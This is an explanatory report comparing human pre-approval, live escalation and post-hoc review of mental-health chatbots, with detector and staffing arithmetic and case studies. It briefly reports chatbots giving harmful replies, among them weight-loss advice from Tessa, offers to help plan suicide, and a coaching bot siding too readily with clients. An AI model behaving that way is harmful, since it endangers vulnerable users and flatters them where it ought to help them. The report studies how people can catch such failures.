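# Human oversight of chatbots that talk to vulnerable people: before, during or after the conversation

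## The people, the systems and the three points at which a human can step in

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write a plausible reply to whatever a person types. Many companies built them for information, office work or entertainment, but people also use them to talk about despair, fear and loneliness, usually with no other human present. Human oversight here means that someone other than the user reads the conversation and has the power to act on it. That person can step in before a reply is sent, while the danger is still present, or afterwards.

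### Who is talking, and to what

Most of the concern is about four overlapping groups. A person in suicidal crisis is thinking about ending their life and may have an intention or a plan. A person with psychosis has lost touch with reality, often through delusions (fixed false beliefs). Mania causes high energy and little need for sleep, and can bring similar beliefs. A person with an eating disorder may ask questions about food or weight that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Minors can be in any of these states, and the system often has to guess their age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company now moves users into a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

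In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the American Psychological Association says people turn to chatbots partly because they are lonely, providers are scarce and the insurance system leaves many without options. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and estimated that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in a slightly differently worded survey a year earlier. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody.

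Estimates for adults depend heavily on the question and the sample. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, found that 16% of US adults had sought mental health information from a chatbot in the past year. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) put weekly use at 35%, but its sample was a commercial panel of adults under 50 that does not represent the country. In that survey, respondents who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. A single survey cannot show whether distress leads people to use chatbots more or heavy use makes their distress worse.

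The systems differ mainly in who runs them and whether a clinician is involved. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini take on any task, and the company may know little about the person typing. Companion apps such as Character.AI offer a character the user can build a relationship with. In a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited by UnHerd (2025), 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion. Purpose-built tools are designed for mental health. Clients of Grow Therapy, a US company, use its coaching chatbot between sessions with a human therapist, as Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*. With this chatbot, a clinician who already knows the client can receive a warning. Other mental health tools may not involve a clinician. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* points out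 that many wellness apps make no medical claims, so regulators do not classify them as treatment.

The main source for the scale of the problem on one general assistant is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared for 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied these shares to 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people with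 signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

Those figures can't be added together because their categories overlap. They count signs in text, not diagnoses, and leave out anyone who hides what they feel. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, a small change in measurement can change the result a lot. It gave no figure for eating disorders. No newer share seems to be public, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls such cases "uncommon" without giving a percentage.

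### One message and its reply

Suppose a man writes to a general assistant at two in the morning that he sees no reason to go on. Software may scan his message for signs of danger. The model drafts an answer, which appears on his screen a moment later. He may write again, and the exchange could run for hours. The company may keep a record.

In pre-approval, a human reads the chatbot's drafted reply before the person sees it, and can change or stop it. Reading a reply after delivery is not pre-approval, nor is reading it beforehand without the power to hold it back. A drafted reply normally reaches the person within seconds, but pre-approval delays it for as long as the reviewer takes.

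In live escalation, the system talks on its own until an alarm or the person's request brings in a human who can still act on the present danger. The alarm is usually an alert, a signal from an automated detector that a conversation may need a human. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature works this way for users who have nominated an adult in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes the process. When the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact gets a brief notice. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. That time is part of the latency, the time between a dangerous message or reply and the first human action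 on it.

In post-hoc review, a human or a program examines replies or whole conversations after they have reached the person, which may be the same day or months later. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

Live escalation and post-hoc review can look alike to the reviewer, since in both cases the chatbot has already replied. They differ in whether the reviewer can still intervene. Whatever the company calls the job, a reviewer who opens the alert about the man after forty minutes, while he is still at risk and within reach, is doing live escalation, while one who opens it the following week is doing post-hoc review.

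### What these timings are not

Testing a model before release lowers the rate of bad replies, but it doesn't let a reviewer stop a particular reply to a person in distress, as pre-approval does. The two are easy to confuse because people read replies early in both. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version.

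Test scores are also misleading when applied to live use. OpenAI picked test cases that were likely to draw bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But UnHerd cited the 91% alongside the million or more weekly conversations about suicide and concluded that the risk was intolerable. OpenAI estimates that the rate of bad replies in ordinary traffic fell by 65%, but it does not give the level it fell from.

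Automated filtering can act in the same gap as pre-approval, but without a human. In September 2025 OpenAI was beginning to route some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model that reasons at more length before it answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In May 2026 the company described "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. Either measure might get the man a better answer at two in the morning, but it would not alert another person.

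The model's trained behavior is different again, because it is part of how the system answers. ChatGPT refers suicidal users in the United States to 988, the national crisis line, and those in Britain to Samaritans. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes this logic as "built into model behavior". The man sees a number, but nobody hears from him unless he uses it. The same 2025 post describes a different route for users who plan to harm somebody else. Their conversations go to a small human team that can take action, including banning accounts.

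One product may combine several of these. When Grow Therapy's safety software identifies a serious concern, it pauses the conversation (automated filtering) and notifies the client's therapist, which makes live escalation possible.

### In the loop and on the loop

Companies often describe oversight as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop." With a human in the loop, nothing goes out without a human decision. A human on the loop supervises while the system acts and can step in. Pre-approval puts a human in the loop. Live escalation puts one on the loop, as does post-hoc review if a person, and not just a program, looks at the results.

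In practice, usage is looser than this. Scult and colleagues call it human-in-the-loop oversight when an expert reviews every output, but their definition doesn't specify when the review happens. A clinician who read every transcript the next morning would meet it but could not have stopped any of the replies. So when a company promises "a human in the loop", readers learn little unless it also states what the human reads and when. Scult and colleagues favor the on-the-loop arrangement because, they argue, people are poor at watching for rare errors. They also have a stake in it, since three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and the other two advise it or collaborate with it on research.

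### How often an alert is right

Live escalation usually depends on a detector to choose which conversations a human sees, and post-hoc review often does too. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A reviewer opening an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alert is real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real:

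PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the number of true alerts, and the bottom line is the number of all alerts, true and false. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision".

At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a million weekly users would include 1,500 real cases. A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its alerts would be real. At 800 million users, the same detector would produce some nine million alerts a week, and at five minutes each they would occupy about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase the share of alerts that are real to 57%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects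 one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company can reduce its reviewers' workload by raising the threshold for an alert, but the detector will then usually miss more people. Real detectors can also fail badly. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts.

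All of this arithmetic assumes that a real case can be defined. In the example, a real case is a user whose words match OpenAI's description, not a user who will attempt suicide. A detector could therefore identify real cases very accurately and still be poor at predicting who will attempt suicide. Research cited in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that traditional risk factors predict suicidal behavior only slightly better than chance. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* likewise rates the predictive power of any such assessment as low.

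### A bad reply, or a person in danger

So far, "a case" has meant a person at risk. Oversight can also be used to find a reply that the system should never have written, and the two do not always occur together.

The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a chatbot that offered to help people talk to spirits or plan a suicide. Those replies were themselves dangerous, so a human who held them back would have prevented some harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even perfect replies would not, on their own, have alerted any of them. A reviewer may also be looking for neither dangerous replies nor users at risk. The Khaleej Times reports that in ChatGPT's earlier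 period, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

| Timing | The system's bad reply | The person's danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | A human can stop it before the person reads it | A human may notice it, but the person waits for an answer and the reader may have no power beyond the text |
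| Live escalation | The person has usually read it already | A human can still act, if the alert is raised and someone responds in time |
| Post-hoc review | Too late for this reply, though the company can correct the system for later users | Often too late |

A timing that suits one of these problems can do badly on the other. If a reviewer needs twenty minutes to approve the answer to the man at two in the morning, he gets a sound reply but has to wait twenty minutes for it. Live escalation at Grow Therapy could miss a poor reply to a calm message, because the safety software looks for warning signs in what the client writes, such as suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms. Clinicians who read conversations afterwards spotted the coach siding too readily with clients in their quarrels with other people.

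Clinicians do not fully agree on what a bad reply is, either. When OpenAI's experts rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. A reply that looks fine alone can also be wrong for the conversation it belongs to. Someone drifting into a delusion may receive fifty mildly agreeable answers, each of which a reviewer would pass if shown it alone. OpenAI made a similar point in a May 2026 post about requests that seem ordinary until they are read beside earlier signs of distress. In its own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, updates that taught the model to use such context improved its rate of safe responses by 50%. A human reviewer who sees only the latest message and the draft reply lacks that context too.

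## Approving each reply before it is sent

In pre-approval, the software holds each answer the model drafts in a queue, along with some of the conversation, until a reviewer is free to read it. The reviewer can release the draft unchanged, edit it first, or reject it and write a reply themselves. The person who sent the message sees no answer until the reviewer has done one of these.

A company's description of its oversight may leave out what happens while a draft waits for review. If the person writes again during that time, the draft may no longer fit, and the model then has to write a new one, which joins the queue. If no reviewer reaches a draft in time, the software must either keep holding it or send it without approval.

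How reviewers edit also affects how long they take. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons corrected a model's draft by hand, they averaged 27.9 seconds per answer. When they typed instructions for the model to make the changes, they averaged 46.4 seconds, partly because they had to check the result. When one surgeon told the model to remove the third sentence, for example, it removed the second.

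Designers have required human approval for every message, for the advice that follows a conversation, or for a script that experts finish before anyone uses it.

### Every message: Koko

Koko is an online peer-support service where people in distress get replies from other users. In October 2022 it let the users writing replies ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for a draft. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, they could then edit, send or reject the draft. The test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

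Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, reported that people rated these messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. The drafts saved time because humans would otherwise have written the whole message. Koko still ended the test after a few days because, Morris said, it "felt kind of sterile".

The test became controversial because Morris's posts on Twitter implied that recipients had not known about the AI. Morris later said that each message included a note about the bot, and that it was Koko's own team who disliked learning of the AI's role. No ethics board had reviewed the experiment. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the medical ethicist Arthur Caplan found it unclear whether users had known and consented.

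The experiment is weak evidence about safety. Morris's figures cover ratings and speed, but not how many drafts were harmful or how many of those the helpers stopped. The helpers' qualifications are also unclear. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* calls them "human support workers", while Gizmodo describes them as fellow users. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that peer support can work very well when people have appropriate training, but that users of systems like Koko do not get that training.

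### Advice after an intake chat: AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version, g-AMIE, which asks questions but leaves all individual advice to a doctor. During the interview, a second program checks each reply for a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient, and can revise it up to three times. No human reads these replies before the patient does. Afterwards, the system writes up the case and drafts a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

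The researchers tested the design on 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. Early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same rules. Raters judged that g-AMIE had followed the ban on individual advice in 90.0% of its interviews, compared with 91.7% for the nurses and assistants and 71.7% for the doctors. The supervising doctors released g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Supervision took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

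This design puts the delay after the interview, when the patient expects one. It would be less help to the man in the earlier example who writes at two in the morning that he sees no reason to go on. He needs a good answer during the chat, when only a program checks g-AMIE's replies.

Researchers from Google and a Boston hospital dropped the sign-off when they tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses itself while a physician watched on a shared screen, ready to interrupt if, for example, a patient seemed likely to harm themselves or somebody else. This arrangement, known as a human on the loop, requires one physician per conversation. None of the physicians had to interrupt, but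 with only 100 conversations, the true rate of necessary interruptions could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded patients with mental health complaints, because no earlier simulation had validated AMIE for psychiatric concerns.

### A script approved in advance: Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of developing an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as body image and the media, which the software delivered in a set order. Experts can take as long as they need to review each line of such a script, and users don't have to wait for approval. But the experts approve each line without knowing what the user will type just before it.

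Tessa's early transcripts show the result. When the chatbot asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, one user answered with self-hatred and said they had no friends or achievements. The chatbot sent its scripted reply, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team found such failures only by reading transcripts afterwards, more than 150,000 lines in six months. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used software that classified each comment's tone to choose a suitable reply. In those transcripts dated March 10, 2020 or later, after many of these changes, they found only a few minor errors.

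For approval, the important difference is between a program that selects lines a human has read and one that composes new lines. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the tone-detecting software meant Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites the same exchange as evidence. But a fixed script produces that exchange when its next line doesn't depend on the user's answer, and the team used the software to fix this problem.

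In 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot Tessa, added a feature that let it generate new answers to users' questions. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports both sides of the dispute that followed. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of its contract with the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It gave her weight-loss advice, and NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots.

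Thompson said at the time that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such replies before (The Washington Times, 2023). Yet in October 2022 NEDA had forwarded a complaint about Tessa's advice on snacks. Rauws said those lines were part of the script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team wrote them. A record of who had approved each line, and in which version, would have settled the matter. Unless later changes are controlled, the original experts' approval is weak evidence of what users will read.

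### Will the reviewer notice the error?

The argument for approving every reply is that language models sometimes write things that could hurt a person in crisis. A competent human would recognize many of these replies and could stop them before the person sees them. For this to make people safer, the reviewer has to notice the error, know enough about the person to recognize it as an error, and work fast enough that the wait does no harm.

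Scult and colleagues, who defend Grow Therapy's on-the-loop system, doubt that reviewers will notice errors in the drafts. Their main evidence is research on vigilance, which goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. After about half an hour, the volunteers missed more of the double steps. Scult and colleagues point out that a better model makes the reviewer's job more like Mackworth's test, because errors become rarer. If one draft in 200 were dangerous, a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would see one about every 100 minutes.

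Reading a message from a distressed person is more absorbing than watching a dial, and the reviewer has to decide whether to approve each reply. Reviewers' attention may therefore decline less than it did in Mackworth's experiments. Scult and colleagues did not measure how well reviewers of chatbot replies perform over a shift.

Someone who reviews finished drafts may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced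 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures do not carry over directly to a working system, because the suggestions did not come from a real product and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, but they suggest that hiring experts will not solve the problem.

The results were milder in the experiment with the eye surgeons. When they could edit by hand, they released 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, after about 21 seconds each, as calculated from the published averages. One surgeon approved advice to wait a week before washing the hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have told a patient to wait two weeks. The surgeons did catch plain mistakes, such as a draft that said cataract surgery does not involve a needle in the eye. Other doctors rated 7 of the hand-edited answers as harmful, compared with 14 of those that the surgeons had written from scratch.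 Sharma and colleagues had no one rate the original drafts, so it is hard to say how much the surgeons' review contributed.

Evidence from patient messages is also mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. The clinicians evidently favored the better drafts, but the ones they used still had about one error for every four drafts, unless they corrected it before sending. The researchers single out omissions as especially hard to deal with, because a busy clinician has to think of something that isn't in the draft. A draft reply to a suicidal person, for example, might not ask whether they are safe right now.

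The AMIE study is the most discouraging on this point. The supervising doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit in about 40% of the sections they read. But according to independent raters, their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. The raters also found that the doctors had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that these results may be partly because they had not trained the doctors for this task, or because the raters pictured a different clinical setting. However, the doctors were consistently able to correct details that the system had made up.

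Automation bias does not always appear. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. Those doctors saw the patients themselves and could check the chatbot against their own information, whereas a reviewer working from a queue usually has only the text.

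Sharma and colleagues suggest conducting periodic audits and requiring reviewers to justify their edits. Audits seem sensible, but a reviewer who must justify every change has one more reason to send the draft unchanged.

### Does the reviewer know enough?

Reviewers can catch some errors only if they know the person receiving the reply. One of the eye surgeons said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a patient from a village, who might swim in a well, than for a patient from a city, who might swim in a pool. A suicidal person's therapist has this kind of knowledge about them, which a stranger reviewing drafts for a chatbot company generally lacks.

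The reviewer may not know who is writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test by Tse and colleagues of messages sent through the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. A parent or another adult had written some of the messages, and the model identified the adult writer in 76% of those cases. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, but one disclosure to the wrong parent could be serious.

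Reviewers with the same facts may still disagree. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026) found that clinicians differ significantly in what they want from a reply to a patient. If five reviewers approve replies to the same person in one night, that person could get five slightly different kinds of answer.

The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the whole conversation, as AMIE's interface does. This is manageable for one message at the end of an interview, but it requires much more reading in a live chat. If a conversation has 15 replies and a different reviewer handles each, the first reads one exchange, the second reads two, and the last reads 15. Together they read 120 exchanges, eight times as many as one person following the conversation from the start.

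A reviewer who has the full transcript may still need to ask the patient something. Some doctors who supervised g-AMIE wanted to contact the patient directly and to have more ways of arranging urgent care.

### Is the wait harmless?

Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot shows how many reviewers even a modest service would need. It held 352,649 conversations in ten months, or about 1,175 a day. Scult and colleagues do not give the number of replies in each, so assume 15, and assume that a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each reply, close to the eye surgeons' average. Then:

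1,175 conversations × 15 replies × 30 seconds ≈ 147 hours of reading a day

If each reviewer can read for six hours in a shift, the company needs about 25 reviewers working every day, including weekends. For a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, approving just one reply per user each week would have taken about 167,000 full-time reviewers.

Hospitals that use AI drafts avoid part of this burden because clinicians can ignore the drafts, whereas a person talking to a chatbot under pre-approval gets no answer if nobody opens the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI tool also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that got no response, which added to the reading. *A scoping review of studies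 on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that drafts were little used in real clinics, nearly always needed editing and did not consistently save time.

Hiring enough people for the average day does not remove the wait, because messages arrive unevenly. Take one reviewer on a night shift. If messages arrive at random, and reading times vary at random around their average, queueing theory gives the average time before the reviewer opens a draft:

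average wait = share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy) × average reading time

If a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and takes an average of 30 seconds to check a reply, the average wait before the check begins is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 × 30 seconds, or 4.5 minutes. This wait grows quickly as the reviewer gets closer to being busy all the time.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before reading begins |
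|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

These are averages, and at 90% load about one message in eight waits more than ten minutes. If every draft took exactly 30 seconds to read, the average wait at that load would be half as long.

A larger team shortens the wait considerably. If ten reviewers shared one queue and each was busy 90% of the time, a message would wait only about 20 seconds on average. But whoever is free takes the next reply, so the reviewer has often not seen the conversation before. They must then either read it from the beginning, which takes far longer than 30 seconds, or judge the reply without it. A company that keeps the same reviewer with each person has to accept longer waits or pay for a lot of idle time.

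None of the studies above measured how people in crisis react to waiting several minutes for a reply. The man writing at two in the morning is used to answers within seconds, so he may assume that the program has broken or that it could not handle what he wrote. He might close the window or switch to a chatbot that has no reviewer. A notice saying that a person is reading his message could reassure him, but it could also make him regret what he wrote. If each of 15 replies waits 4.5 minutes for a reviewer, who then reads it for half a minute, he would spend an hour and a quarter waiting.

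### Where approval still fits

Approval works best when nobody needs the answer immediately. A message about next steps after an intake interview can wait for a doctor, and so can a treatment plan. Illinois already requires a licensed professional to approve treatment plans drafted by AI. Koko's arrangement also makes sense where a human would be writing anyway, if the helpers are trained and recipients know about the AI.

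Fixed scripts remain useful for narrow purposes. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* concerns a rule-based chatbot that gives one 30-minute session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Its designers developed the session with health professionals and people who had recovered. JEM, another rule-based chatbot about body image and eating disorders, is in public use in Australia and Canada. Users who responded to the survey in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reported high satisfaction. High satisfaction does not show that every scripted line suits every user, as Tessa's transcripts showed.

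A company could also hold back only the replies that a detector flags as risky and send the rest immediately. This would greatly reduce staffing costs, but the people in the most danger would wait the longest, and any risky reply the detector missed would reach the person without review.

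## Detecting, during a conversation, that a human is needed

If replies go out before any human has read them, software has to select the conversations a human will see. Detection software varies in how much of a conversation it analyzes and when. The timing matters to a person in danger, because no human can step in until the software raises an alert.

### How software raises an alert

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a word or phrase from a list. It works instantly but also flags many harmless messages. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Cerebral, a US telehealth company, used on patients' messages to their clinicians. Patients sent 102,471 messages in October 2022. The list flagged 9,795, of which fewer than 6% were real crises. A statistical model then scored those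 messages, raising the share of real crises among flagged messages to 66%. Four crisis messages never reached the model because they used phrases missing from the list, such as "tired of being alive".

A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, can categorize a message by its whole wording instead of by set phrases. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a small one on active conversations on Claude.ai. It flags talk of suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. A flag triggers a banner with helplines but doesn't bring a person into the chat.

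Another option is a second language model that runs in parallel with the chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. A fast model first converts the user's messages into numbers that represent their meaning and flags any that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to filter out false alarms. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a human.

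A questionnaire can detect suicidal thoughts that people have not mentioned in a chat. Sona, another mental health chatbot, gives its users the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm in the past two weeks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) set the software to raise an alert for any answer other than "not at all". In the second phase of their study, 650 participants set off 234 alerts through the questionnaire and 50 through their conversations. But participants filled in the questionnaire only at the start and 30 days later, so it could not detect a crisis that began on day 10 until day 30.

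The 50 conversational alerts came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, that read the whole transcript after each chat had ended. It raised an alert if it found suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. It also received summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but could not raise an alert based on these alone.

### When a human can first know

Suppose a man messages a chatbot at 2:00 in the morning and hints that everyone would manage fine without him. At 2:20 he says openly that he wants to die, and he goes on talking until 3:30.

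| Detector | What it reads | Earliest alert |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | One message | 2:20, if the list contains his words |
| Classifier on each message | One message | 2:20, or 2:00 if it recognizes the hint |
| Second language model in parallel | The conversation so far, if the designers provide it | Shortly after 2:00 if it recognizes the hint, otherwise shortly after 2:20 |
| Questionnaire | Answers to fixed questions | Whenever he last filled it in, perhaps weeks ago |
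| Check of the finished transcript | The whole conversation | After 3:30 |

If humans check only the finished transcript, none of them can know about his open statement for at least 70 minutes. Until the chat ends, he has only the chatbot's response. That response should come sooner, because Sona's instructions tell it to respond to direct disclosures and to ask a direct safety question when several indirect warning signs occur together.

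This delay is easy to overlook in published response times. Glasner and colleagues report that clinicians first tried to reach participants an average of 11.5 minutes after detection. For conversational alerts, that figure leaves out the time between the worrying message and the end of the chat.

Detectors that check single messages can be slow too. At Cerebral, the median time from a patient's message to the system's alert was 8 to 11 minutes, depending on the day. Crisis specialists then usually dealt with the alert within a minute, so almost all the delay came before a human saw anything. This was still much faster than before, when patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response.

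One advantage of waiting until a chat ends is that later messages can explain earlier ones. For example, a frightening line may turn out to be a song lyric. A company could run the same check after every message, but the model would then have to judge an unfinished conversation.

### How accurate the detectors are

Sona's transcript check has some of the best published results. Glasner and colleagues tested it on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of 600 conversations from *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote the conversations based on real Reddit posts, and four mental health professionals labeled them turn by turn, marking the first ambiguous hint of a crisis separately from the point where a specific crisis became explicit.

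The check flagged all 58 conversations that contained active, ongoing suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%). It also flagged two of the 309 clear negatives, which were conversations with neither an explicit ongoing crisis nor an early hint of one, giving a specificity of 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

These two groups add up to 367 conversations, so the calculation leaves out the other 233. Under the study's definitions, those would include conversations with only an early hint, with ongoing self-harm, or with a passive wish to be dead. Leaving out ambiguous conversations inflates the specificity, because a detector is most likely to raise a false alarm when a harmless conversation resembles a crisis. Suppose that 60 of the 233 needed no human and the check flagged 15 of them. It would then have left 352 of 369 harmless conversations unflagged, a specificity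 of 95.4%. The omission can also inflate sensitivity, since hints are easier to miss than open statements.

Some of the 309 negatives were harder to classify, though. Only 160 of the 600 conversations have no crisis label at all, so nearly half of the 309 must describe a past crisis, which a poor detector could mistake for a present one.

Byun and colleagues gave language models a harder task on the same conversations. After each message from the user, the model had to decide from the conversation so far whether that message revealed a crisis, of what kind, and whether it was still going on. They scored the answers with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 57. It scored 70 when it only had to label the conversation as a whole. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better,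 but live escalation depends on recognizing a crisis when it begins, which is harder than recognizing that a conversation contained one.

The Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application (ASTRA) also reads whole conversations, but it looks for bad replies as well as for people in danger. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested it on 100 transcripts invented by licensed clinicians. They had asked the clinicians to make about half of the risky behavior subtle. ASTRA, which runs on a version of GPT-5, checked each transcript for eight problems, four concerning the user and four concerning the chatbot.

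ASTRA found every transcript in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms for that category. There were few such transcripts, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. ASTRA caught only 74% of the transcripts in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or otherwise responded badly to it. If real conversations resembled the test, a company using ASTRA to find such replies would miss about one in four. Szoke and colleagues warn that their results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real use.

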